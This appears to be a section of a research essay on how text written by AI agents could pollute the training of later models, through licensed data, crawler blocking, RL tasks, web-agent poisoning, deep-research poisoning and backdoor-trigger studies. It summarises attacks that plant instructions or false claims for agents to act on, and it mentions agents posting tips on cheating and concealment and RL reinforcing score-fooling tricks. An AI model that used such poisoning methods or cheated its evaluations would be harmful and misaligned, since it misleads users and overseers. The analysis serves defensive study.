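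Astra's hidden traits could pass on much more easily if it wrote training data for a later version built on the same parameters, because the two models would share a base. The same could happen through the web if agents running on a model posted text publicly and the developer then continued training that model on newly crawled pages. A developer that pretrains each new model from scratch avoids this route, even if it keeps all the agents' posts in its training data.

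## Do licensed and private sources keep agents' text out?

Developers can also replace crawled text with material they license, buy or collect from their own users. How well this keeps out text by AI agents depends mainly on who can contribute to each source. A book printed in 1995 contains no text by agents, and they cannot add any now. But a social media platform that anyone can join is about as open to agents as the rest of the web, even if the developer owns it or pays for access.

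OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI list both licensed and private sources in their training summaries, and Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* adds that Google trains on commercially licensed data.

| | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude Opus 5) | Google (Gemini 3 Pro) | xAI (Grok 4.5 and 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed or private collections | Partnerships that may include non-public archives; other private datasets | Commercial licences; private datasets; physical texts | Commercial licences; private datasets on education, science and mathematics | Commercial licences; private datasets |
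| User data | ChatGPT and Codex sessions | Chats and coding sessions; employees' use of internal models | Chats with Gemini Apps | Chats with Grok; "anonymized Cursor workflow data" |
| Paid work | Data from vendors and experienced professionals | Ratings by human reviewers | Data from Google's own workforce | Data from employees and tutors |

### How much text could this be?

None of the four companies names a licensor or gives the size of a collection. When asked about commercial licences, OpenAI ticked "Other" rather than yes or no, and explained that its partnerships may include the right to display a partner's content in its products, access to non-public material, or both. A newspaper's deal with OpenAI therefore may not have added any articles to Astra's training data.

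A book of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, so a million such books come to about 133 billion. For news, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, removed the pages of 1,158 publishers from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus of about 4.5 trillion tokens. This shrank the corpus by roughly 4%, or about 180 billion tokens. The publishers' full archives would be larger, because FineWeb-Edu keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational.

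Together, the million books and the news would fill about 3% of a 10-trillion-token training set, the smallest size in the companies' range. A developer could train on the best text several times, but filling the set without repeats would take about 75 million books. Archives of this size can only supplement a crawl of trillions of tokens.

### Books, archives and news

Old books are the cleanest source on the list because of their age, but a book printed in 2026 may contain pages that a model wrote. Anthropic doesn't give publication dates for the physical texts used to train Opus 5. Because nearly every book carries a date, unlike most web pages, a developer could limit its books to those published before ChatGPT's release much more reliably than it could filter its crawl by date. Like a frozen crawl, though, old books don't cover recent events.

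An outside agent would have to break into the owner's systems to plant text in a closed archive. But an archive that is still growing will include whatever its owner publishes, and for a news publisher that may include articles drafted with a model. The machine text that Visokay and colleagues found on high-ranked domains is weak evidence about newsrooms, because those domains include many other kinds of site. Their figure also doesn't show how much of the text an editor had checked. An editor would surely notice an article of hacking tips for AI agents, but might miss a plausible false claim that a reporter's chatbot had repeated from another source.

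Journalists can also bring agents' text into an archive by quoting it. News reports about DseWiki, for example, describe the agents' tips on cheating and concealment. A licensed archive from 2026 could therefore affect what a future model learns about how AI systems behave, even if people wrote every article in it.

AI companies may collect some licensed text by crawling publishers' websites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) found that the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Le Monde and several other newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers while blocking those of other AI companies, and attributed this to licensing agreements. If OpenAI collects these articles with its ordinary crawler, it may also collect readers' comments, which agents can write.

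### Open platforms

xAI pretrained Grok 4.5 partly on posts from X, its own social media platform. Anyone can open an account on X, and software can run one. The same is true of Reddit. Paying for such a platform's data, or owning the platform, gives a developer reliable access to the posts but no control over who wrote them.

A platform's owner has a better chance of finding agents than a crawler does, because it has login records and exact posting times that a crawler usually can't get. It could look for accounts that post at suspiciously regular intervals, as *The Moltbook Illusion* did. xAI mentions only general filtering for quality and safety. It doesn't report how many of the accounts in its training data were automated, so the share of agent-written posts could be negligible or substantial.

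xAI also leaves out posts by X users who have opted out of training. This is a reasonable courtesy to those users, but it could slightly raise the proportion of automated posts. A person who cares about how companies use their writing might well opt out, while someone running an account to influence future models would not.

Google may be in a similar position with YouTube. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU to probe Google’s use of content for AI* describes the European Commission's concern that video uploaders must let Google use their data for purposes including AI training. If so, Google would need no separate licence for the material. Agents as well as people could upload it.

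### Chats and coding sessions

All four companies train on some user data, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Models write much of this text, because one side of every chat comes from a model. In a session with a coding agent such as OpenAI's Codex, the agent may write nearly everything after the first request. A user asked for this work, so the agent isn't rogue, and the developer normally knows which model did it. But if the agent cheated on a test or concealed an error during the session, the log contains an example of that behaviour, and the developer has to notice it before training on the log.

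Training on users' chats can also bring in polluted web pages. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training text and another, ChatGPT-User, to fetch a page when a user's question calls for it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a site could block GPTBot but admit ChatGPT-User, and that its text could still be used for training if a developer trained on users' chats without further filtering. They raise this as a possibility and don't report a case of it. A developer that stopped crawling at the end of 2025 could likewise train on a page that an agent wrote in 2026, if the page was fetched during a chat.

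Two of Anthropic's sources need particular care. Anthropic may train on data from its employees' use of internal-only models, some of which may not have gone through pre-release tests. Its training data policy also lists conversations flagged for breaking its usage policy. These contain an unusually high concentration of bad behaviour, but Anthropic may use them mainly to build the detection tools that the policy describes, where harmful text is useful if it is labelled as harmful.

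xAI added data from Cursor, a program in which people write code with AI agents, to the training data for Grok 4.6. xAI doesn't specify what this data contains or which models produced it. It started training Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5's trained parameters, so any sessions that Grok 4.5 wrote would have come from a closely matched model. Subliminal learning is strongest between such models, so training on those sessions could in principle make Grok 4.6 permanently adopt behaviour that Grok 4.5 showed only because a user had asked for it. There is no evidence that this happened.

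### Material from paid experts

A rogue agent has no obvious way to insert text into material that a developer commissions from doctors, lawyers or programmers. The more likely problem is that the experts use models themselves. xAI openly says that its tutors, whom it pays to produce training examples, used the company's own models to make text and audio conversations for training.

OpenAI reports that experienced professionals helped create examples of real-world knowledge work, but doesn't say whether they were allowed to use a chatbot. An expert who pastes in a chatbot's answer passes on whatever falsehoods the chatbot learned from its training data, as synthetic text would. The developer is also less likely to catch them, because it paid for an expert's judgement and may check the answer less closely. None of the four companies describes a check for pasted chatbot answers in its training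 summary.

### Who blocks the crawlers?

Publishers who refuse to supply text can also change what is left in a crawl. A site's owner can use a file called robots.txt to ask named crawlers to stay away. Compliance is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say their crawlers comply, and studies have found that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, does too. If careful publishers refuse more often than careless ones, good pages will make up a smaller share of the crawl.

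Longpre and colleagues documented the start of this trend in *Consent in Crisis*, their 2024 audit of sites used in three AI training datasets. The audit found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, but on only 3.4% of a random sample, according to Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026).

The gap is especially wide among news sites. In September 2025, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Of the outlets with high ratings for factual reporting, 55.4% disallowed GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ratings. Politically neutral outlets also disallowed it far more often (58.0%) than left-leaning (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

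*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) reports a similar gap using the same ratings. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

Some sites also block crawlers at the server, which doesn't return the page. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocked them. Counting only robots.txt blocks therefore underestimates how many misinformation sites a crawler can't read, but server blocking does little to widen the gap between the two groups.

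Refusal is much rarer on ordinary websites than on news sites, and it often isn't the owner's decision. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for signals against AI training. The share of sites with such a signal ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and 78% of the Czech signals came from the default settings of a platform or hosting company. A web shop that inherits such a setting may be no more careful than one that doesn't. These rates are probably somewhat low, because Lawenda took the sites from Common Crawl's records, which leave out sites that block its crawler. In a random sample from the Slovak registry, 4.30% opted out.

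### Does blocking concentrate the pollution?

None of these studies measured how much of the remaining crawl is machine-written, whether by AI agents or otherwise. The claim that blocking makes the crawl more polluted is an inference from which sites block. It is plausible because popular sites block crawlers more often than others, and Visokay and colleagues found less machine-written text on well-linked domains.

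We can put an upper limit on the effect. Let $p$ be the polluted fraction of crawled text, as before, and let $r$ be the fraction of all crawled text that disappears because of blocking. In the worst case, everything that disappears is clean, and the polluted fraction of the rest becomes

$$p' = \frac{p}{1-r}.$$

Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu every site that blocked a major AI crawler in January 2025, which removed 8% of its tokens. With $r = 0.08$, a polluted fraction of 0.1% would rise to at most 0.109%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu pages from popular sites and found that more than 20% of the text collected before 2024 came from sites that blocked Common Crawl by August 2025. A loss of 20% would raise the polluted fraction to at most 0.125%. Longpre and colleagues counted restrictions in websites' terms of service as well and found that they covered 45% of C4,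 another large web dataset. If developers obeyed all of those restrictions, the polluted fraction would rise to at most about 0.18%.

The effect within a single subject can be larger. If GPTBot keeps access to 96.3% of the low-rated news outlets and 44.6% of the high-rated ones, the ratio of low-rated to high-rated outlets in its crawl more than doubles. That could matter for a false claim about a current event, where news sites supply much of the training text, but it would matter much less for a claim about refrigerators.

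Studies of actual training data show smaller or less certain changes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 portions of FineWeb, the broader dataset that FineWeb-Edu comes from. Text from outlets with high factual ratings fell from 0.46% of tokens to 0.26%. They don't claim that blocking caused the fall, and the comparison begins three years before OpenAI announced that sites could block GPTBot. They also looked for a decline in educational quality, but the share of text that passed the threshold for FineWeb-Edu rose from 8.3% before 2022 to about 9.7% since.

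Fan and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, one with the blocked sites included and one without. Removing these sites hardly changed the mix of subjects, apart from less news and science and more personal blogs. Average scores on ten general tests were 42.5 with the blocked sites and 42.8 without them. But the model trained without them did worse on questions about facts that someone had altered to mislead. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspaper articles help a model resist such falsehoods. If so, blocking could make a model easier to mislead even if it added no polluted text to the training data.

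Blocking a site is less effective because other sites republish its articles. In FineWeb-Edu, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with the New York Times. After Fan and colleagues removed the blocked sites, the figure was still 0.267%.

The loss may matter more for recent pollution if developers apply current opt-outs to older pages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this for the open language model in *Apertus*, removing text from sites that had since blocked popular AI crawlers. OpenAI also applies available opt-out signals to public web datasets, though it doesn't say how far back. A newspaper that opts out this year can therefore remove decades of its articles from training data, including everything it published before language models could write.

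Blocking removes pages without adding polluted ones, so the amount of polluted text rises only if the developer replaces the missing pages with more from the sites that remain. A developer with a licence could use the blocked articles instead.

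## Does reinforcement learning cut the tie to the web?

Some reinforcement learning (RL) needs no collected text. A developer can give a model a mathematics problem whose answer a program can check, and the model writes the rest of the training text. If RL made up most of training, pollution in crawled, synthetic and licensed text might matter much less. RL now takes a large part of the computing power at some companies, but that share is weak evidence of where a model's knowledge comes from. Some RL tasks also come from the web.

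### How much computing power goes to RL?

RL used to be a very small part of training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most developers once used 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as for all of post-training. This began to change around September 2024 with reasoning models, which learn through RL to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase the computing power for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from a hundredth of the amount used for pretraining to the same amount in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year.

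The best-known claim that RL had caught up with pretraining came in July 2025, when xAI said in *Grok 4* (2025) that it had used its cluster of 200,000 graphics processors to run RL "at pretraining scale". Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that this was ten times as much computing power as xAI used on RL for Grok 3. xAI didn't say what percentage of Grok 4's training was RL, and "scale" could mean processors, hours or calculations, so the claim doesn't show that RL made up half of the training.

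The difference matters because processors do fewer calculations per hour during RL, when the model spends much of the time writing its attempts. In a study of development costs, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a processor's peak speed and pretraining 15–35%. If Grok 4's RL and pretraining took equal processor time, the midpoints of those ranges would put RL's share of the calculations at

$$\frac{0.125}{0.125 + 0.25} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

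Epoch AI also estimated that training Grok 4 took 246 million processor-hours in total, but it did not separate RL from pretraining and warned that xAI's public statements are often vague.

Composer 2.5 is a coding model that Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that 85% of the model's computing power went into "additional training and RL". RL's own share was less than 85%, because the additional training includes further pretraining on code, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. The other 15% is presumably Moonshot's original training, which Composer 2.5 builds on. If Cursor had doubled its own part of the training, Moonshot's share would have fallen to about 8%, but Composer 2.5 would still have started from a model trained on the same web pages.

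Other signs of the shift are less direct. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind and Meta, now works mostly on RL. But this describes only one supplier's orders, which don't include web crawls. The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If so, OpenAI came close to freezing its crawl by accident. That ended with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did not build from an earlier model and whose crawl runs to May 2026.

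### What a score can teach

The share of computing power used for reinforcement learning (RL) is a poor measure of how much of a model's knowledge comes from it, because RL gives the model much less information than pretraining does for the same amount of computation. In pretraining, the model can learn from every token of text, whereas in RL on a task with a pass-or-fail score, it may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single "yes" or "no".

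Information theory puts a number on this. If the model passes with probability $p$, the result carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is one bit when the model passes half the time, and about 0.47 bits when it passes 90% of the time, because the result is then less of a surprise.

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model gets per token from reinforcement learning and from pretraining. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a model can partly guess the next token from the text before it, so Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an attempt at a hard mathematics problem can run to more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less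 than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take a million tokens, the figure is less than a millionth of a bit.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* makes the same argument and supplies totals. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made about 5.3 million attempts during RL, so its scores held at most about 5.3 million bits. That is about 0.7 megabytes, less than many phone photographs. At 3 bits each, the 23 million tokens of collected Moltbook posts hold

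$$\frac{23\ \text{million} \times 3}{5.3\ \text{million}} \approx 13$$

times as much information as all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's scores. (The 3 bits is an average for ordinary text, and forum posts that repeat each other would hold less.)

Experiments support the idea that RL adds little information to a model. Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most one bit per attempt, or about 320,000 bits in total. Training a LoRA addition with 3 million parameters worked as well as training all 8 billion parameters of the model. A summary of *TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta, describes a more extreme case in which RL on just 13 parameters brought a version of Qwen2.5 to 91% on a test of school mathematics. Thirteen numbers of 32 bits each hold 416 bits, far too few to encode the mathematics the test requires, so the mathematics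 must already have been in the model. Qwen2.5's pretraining did include data that improves its mathematics, which is partly why Thinking Machines Lab used Llama for its main tests.

Ord himself lists several limits to the argument. The figures are the most a model could learn, and it may learn less in either kind of training. Developers can also score partial success, which provides more than one bit of information. In a reply to related work by Ord, Epoch AI adds that there is little data on scaling RL and that RL has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3.

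More importantly, bits measure the quantity of information, not its value. Much of what pretraining offers is trivial, such as the exact wording of a hasty message-board comment, while knowing whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always useful. The reasoning models improved far more than a count of bits would suggest. A few bits can also do harm. Moving a model from one of four possible answers to another takes about two bits, so an RL run has ample capacity to teach a false belief if its scores reward one, but not enough to replace most of what the model learned from text.

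### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether RL adds abilities to a model or mainly makes it use the ones from pretraining more reliably. The case for selection starts from how the scoring works. In a common method, which Thinking Machines Lab used, the model attempts each problem several times, and the training software compares each attempt's score $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

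$$A_i = r_i - \bar{r}.$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of RL can therefore only build on what the model already does at least occasionally.

RL usually has a lot of existing ability to build on. *Weblica* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that learned to operate websites through worked examples and then RL. It completed 39.2% of test tasks with one attempt at each, and 68.8% when it had eight attempts and needed only one success. More training could raise the single-attempt score by nearly 30 points just by making those occasional successes reliable, without adding any new ability. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which applied RL to unfinished models at different points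 in pretraining, found that a base model's performance predicts how well RL will work, and that relevant pretraining data matters more than model size.

The same paper also finds evidence for the other side: RL early in pretraining can expand the range of what a model produces. *Search-on-Graph-R1* (2026), a study of models trained to look up answers in a database of linked facts, offers more modest evidence. RL added 7.8 percentage points to the model's score after training on worked examples when there were only 2,700 questions to train on, but only 2.4 points when there were 8,700. The model seems to have learned through RL much of what the extra examples would have shown it. Ord notes that RL can clearly create abilities outside language models, since DeepMind's game-playing systems used it to become far better than people at Go.

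Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Small steps in training can add up to a strategy that the base model would almost never have produced, especially over a long run. But neither side claims that RL on mathematics and code teaches a model who won an election or what a refrigerator costs to run, facts that still come from text.

Selection could also work against the developer. Suppose that a model has read the tips on cheating that OpenAI's agents left on DseWiki, and that it tries one of them in one attempt out of a thousand. If the trick fools the scoring program, RL will make the model use it more often. The polluted text supplied the idea and the developer's own training made it a habit. Nobody has shown this happening with text from the web, and a model can discover a flaw in a scoring program without having read about it. Still, it is a reason not to assume that more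 RL always dilutes what a model learned in pretraining. (Whether effects of polluted pretraining survive later training is a separate question.)

### Tasks made from web pages

The RL described so far uses problems whose answers a program can check, and there aren't enough of them. Models stop improving once they have learned what they can from a set of tasks, and experts have to build many of the programs that generate and score new tasks. For Grok 4, xAI expanded its checkable tasks from mainly mathematics and coding to "many more domains". The web is an obvious source of material for these domains.

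*Golden Goose* (2026) describes a way to turn internet text into RL tasks even when nobody can verify the text. Its dataset, GooseReason-0.7M, adds such tasks to an existing RL collection. One simple way to make such a task is to hide a step in an explanation and have the model choose it from several candidates. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and applies RL directly to the pretraining text. The page itself can then supply the correct answer, for instance if the model's score depends on how well it predicts the next passage.

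Agent-written text could influence both the questions and the reference answers in tasks like these. For example, a task-writing model might use the false comment that unplugging a fridge for an hour each night halves its electricity use to write a multiple-choice question with "half" as the reference answer. If the model in training picks "half" in four of sixteen attempts, the average score is 0.25. The four false answers get $A_i = 0.75$ and the other twelve, including any correct ones, get $-0.25$, so training would push the model towards the false answer.

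An open question would be safer. A model that knows anything about refrigerators might never answer "half" unprompted, so all sixteen attempts would score zero and the false answer key would have no effect. This gives RL some protection that pretraining lacks, because in pretraining the model learns from the false sentence however unlikely it seemed. The protection is weakest when the model already half believes the claim, or has no idea and guesses. A developer could also have a strong model answer each question first and discard questions where its answer differs from the key, although this would lose some of the hardest valid questions.

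### Agents that search while they train

Developers also use RL to teach models to search and browse. xAI used it to train Grok 4 to choose its own queries, browse the web and search posts on X. xAI's announcement doesn't specify whether the model saw live pages or stored copies during training. A model that browses live pages during training could read something an agent posted only hours earlier.

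Many researchers avoid live pages because websites change, so the same attempt might succeed one day and fail the next. *Weblica* offers reproducible web environments instead. *WebFactory* (2026) builds an offline version of each site, with a map of its pages and a fixed snapshot of its data, then generates tasks and checks the answers against that snapshot. *Search-on-Graph-R1* replaces web pages with a database. Agents cannot add text to a finished snapshot, but a snapshot made this year could include text that agents had already posted.

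| Kind of RL | Questions and reference answers | Pages read during an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics or code with automatic checks | Open to agents' text only if the developer takes problems from the web | None |
| Tasks made from web pages | Open to agents' text | Usually only the source page |
| Search in stored copies of sites | Open to text posted before the copy | Open to text posted before the copy |
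| Search on the live web | Depends on where the questions come from | Open to new text throughout training |
| Sessions with real users | Users set the tasks, and their reactions supply the score | Open to new text if the agent can browse |

Cursor already does what the last row describes. It gives real users versions of Composer that are still in training, uses their interactions as reward signals, and releases an improved version several times a day. A stored copy of the web would not help there, because the users' work happens in the present.

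A page that a model reads during an attempt affects it differently from a page in pretraining. In the usual design, the software adjusts the model only on the tokens the model wrote, so the model learns from how it responded to the page rather than learning to repeat it. If the model follows a forum post's advice to skip a safety check and still passes the task, the positive score applies to every step of the attempt, including the decision to skip the check.

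*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested a closely related problem. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent carry out tasks on websites, then train a cheaper "student" on the recordings. The researchers hid instructions and a trigger in some of the pages, which made the teacher send private information to an outside server. In their web-browsing test, this produced 1,242 bad recordings out of about 54,000, or 2.3%. The attacker never touched the training data directly. Across the paper's attacks, small numbers of poisoned examples were enough to make a student leak confidential information more than 80% of the time when it encountered the trigger. Four programs meant to catch such behaviour failed to stop it.

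The students in that experiment learned by imitation, and a later round of RL made them better at ordinary tasks without removing the hidden behaviour. The instructions were also deliberate attacks that the teacher obeyed. Stronger teachers may refuse more of them, and most of what agents have posted so far contains no instructions for visiting agents. The experiment still shows that a web page can influence a model's parameters through an agent's actions, even if no crawler collected the page. If a company blocks a site from its crawl but lets its training agents visit it, the site can still affect the model.

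### Search after training

A finished model can read polluted pages when it searches the web on a user's behalf, even though its parameters don't change. This exposure is much more immediate than exposure through a crawl. By Graf and colleagues' figures, a planted comment has about a 4% chance of reaching a training set, and months may pass before anyone uses the resulting model. A search engine can return the same comment within days.

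In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how easily this could happen with systems that run many searches and write a report with citations. They gave three open systems (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics. Between 17% and 23% of the addresses the systems retrieved belonged to sites where users supply the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube. Such sites accounted for 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research. The open systems also retrieved the same few pages repeatedly. For example, OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

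This makes the target easy to find, since an attacker can look for the page the systems keep returning to on a topic without guessing what users will ask. The researchers simulated the attack by altering search results before they reached the system, without changing any real site. In one example, they added a 12-word recommendation for an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the search preview of a Reddit post about food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then called the restaurant "highly recommended" and cited the post.

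With about 13 words added to one page, the altered text reached the system in 57–76% of runs, and 38–51% of the reports in those runs mentioned the invented item. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that the item appeared in the reports from roughly a fifth to two fifths of all runs. The attack also worked when the systems read whole Reddit threads in which the planted text was at most 4% of the words. When a system retrieved the thread, 30–53% of reports mentioned the item. In another test with 460 risky questions about dietary supplements, a single altered page led the systems to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

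These rates apply to text that someone wrote to persuade and placed on a page chosen for its reach. A rogue agent's notes to other agents on a dormant wiki would rarely turn up in a search for restaurants. The researchers also couldn't test the commercial systems fully without planting text on the live web. Still, agents have been posting on sites such as wikis and forums, and the defences were disappointing. Excluding all user-written pages stopped the attack but made the reports worse, and programs that looked for odd text in the sources or the reports didn't reliably detect the attack.

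Models are less likely to accept a false claim when they can check it. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, gave AI security agents false write-ups about breaking into practice systems. The agents tended to reject a false claim if the program code contradicted it. When only the model's own knowledge contradicted the claim, results varied by model, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some claims that the older Opus 4 had accepted. Both accepted false claims about outside software they couldn't inspect. When the researchers withheld competing sources, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google adopted the false claim in all 23 runs compared.

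One practice task shows how much the available evidence matters. Its false write-up misled all three companies' models in the comparison, but an agent working through the full task rejected it after finding code that contradicted it. Newer models will presumably be trained on more information and catch more false claims. But their training can't cover events that happen after it ends, which are what a model with search most needs to look up. Telling the agents to verify claims, or giving them several sources, helped when good evidence existed but helped less when little had been written on the subject. When a software flaw is new, an agent's early post may be the only source for a while.

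A developer that freezes its crawl and relies on search for fresh facts is therefore still exposed to the polluted web, but through search instead of training. The large advantage is that mistakes become easier to trace and correct. A report with citations shows which page misled the model. A moderator can delete that page, or the developer can block the site, and later answers will no longer draw on it. After news of their work spread, Zhang and colleagues learned that a Reddit community on medical supplements had recognised it was under attack and changed its moderation. A model that learned a false claim in pretraining would go on repeating it without naming a source.

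Correcting the page doesn't help someone who has already bought the supplement, or reverse a command that an agent has already run. The developer also has to keep the affected chat logs out of its next training set, or the false claim could persist in the next model even after the page is corrected.

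## Does less polluted text mean less effect?

The reassuring argument also depends on harm falling along with the polluted share of training text, but a developer can lower that share while increasing the amount of polluted text.

Take two invented training sets. In both, one web token in 100,000 is polluted and everything from other sources is clean.

| | Older set | Newer set |
|---|---|---|
| All training text | 15 trillion tokens | 45 trillion tokens |
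| Fraction from the web | 80% | 40% |
| Web text | 12 trillion tokens | 18 trillion tokens |
| Polluted text | 120 million tokens | 180 million tokens |
| Polluted share of all text | 0.0008% | 0.0004% |

The newer set has half the polluted share of the older one, but 50% more polluted text. If harm is proportional to the share, the newer model is affected half as badly as the older one, but if harm is proportional to the amount, the newer model is affected 1.5 times as badly. The effect might also level off once a model has seen enough polluted text, in which case both models would be affected about equally.

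### How many documents are enough?

Researchers used to think of poisoning mainly in terms of the share of training text that was polluted. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and polluted up to 0.1% of the text. They tested four effects. Three depended on a trigger: producing gibberish, repeating private text from the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth was a slanted belief, such as a preference for one brand of printer, which needed no trigger.

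When polluted text made up 0.1% of the training data, every effect except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived post-training. One of the finished models generated the false claim that Texas is slightly smaller than California. The gibberish effect survived even at 0.001%, or about a million tokens.

If the effect depends on the share of polluted text rather than the amount, growing training sets protect models, because an attacker who can write only so many pages controls a shrinking fraction of the text. These experiments couldn't test this because every training set had 100 billion tokens, so the share and the amount always changed together.

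In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the number of polluted documents from the effect of their share of the training text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a limited computing budget. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 polluted documents at random through each training set, regardless of its size. These documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. Running each combination three times took 72 models.

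The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output, meaning how improbable the text was, token by token. A rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice. With 250 documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training set for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This 22-fold fall in the share made no clear difference.

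Larger models learn from fewer examples, so their size might have cancelled out the dilution. In that case, a developer who added clean text without enlarging the model would still gain some protection. Souly and colleagues partly tested this possibility by also training the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of polluted documents still largely determined the result.

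They found the same pattern in two further tests. In one, they resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The polluted share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but models that had seen the same number of polluted examples learned the switch about equally well. In the other, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many polluted ones were needed.

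The likely reason is that ordinary text doesn't use the trigger, so even billions of clean documents don't teach the model to respond to it differently. Further training on clean text can still weaken the response. When Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia on clean text alone, the language switch slowly became less reliable, at a speed that varied with how they had first mixed in the polluted text.

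The study does not show that 250 bad pages are enough to ruin any model. The responses it tested, gibberish and a change of language, are simple. It leaves open whether more complicated ones need more examples and whether any of them would survive realistic post-training. Its largest training set had 260 billion tokens, and the older set in the invented example is nearly 60 times larger. All 250 documents also taught the same response to the same trigger. OpenAI's agents made about 60 times that many edits to DseWiki, but nothing suggests that those edits all taught the same thing.

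### Facts, preferences and general quality

The share of polluted text may matter more when a model learns facts than when it learns triggers. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) describes how the amount a model learns from one part of its training mix changes suddenly when that part's share, or the model's size, passes a threshold. A plausible explanation is that a small model has limited room for facts, and training fills it first with whatever reduces the model's errors most often.

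With a threshold like this, the benefit of halving the share would depend on where the share started. If it started just above the threshold, halving it might keep the model from learning a false claim at all, which is much better than a proportionate improvement. Halving might achieve very little if the share remained well above the threshold afterward.

Slanted preferences seem to follow the amount of polluted text more closely, judging by models that Graf and colleagues trained on planted comparisons between companies. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and the planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of their training data. To test for a slant, the researchers swapped the company names in sentences that favoured the promoted company and checked which version each model assigned a higher probability. At the highest share, the 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the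 promoted company 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so for any given share of polluted text in the training data, larger models trained on more of it. This allows comparisons between pairs of models trained on similar amounts of polluted text, but with shares that differ tenfold.

| Polluted text read | Smaller model, higher share | Larger model, lower share |
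|---|---|---|
| About 0.3 million tokens | 65 million parameters, 0.01%: +9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001%: +11.1 points |
| 0.5–0.6 million tokens | 150 million parameters, 0.01%: +16.0 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.001%: +11.2 points |
| About 3 million tokens | 65 million parameters, 0.1%: +18.6 points | 709 million parameters, 0.01%: +17.6 points |
| 5–6 million tokens | 150 million parameters, 0.1%: +20.1 points | 1.3 billion parameters, 0.01%: +18.7 points |

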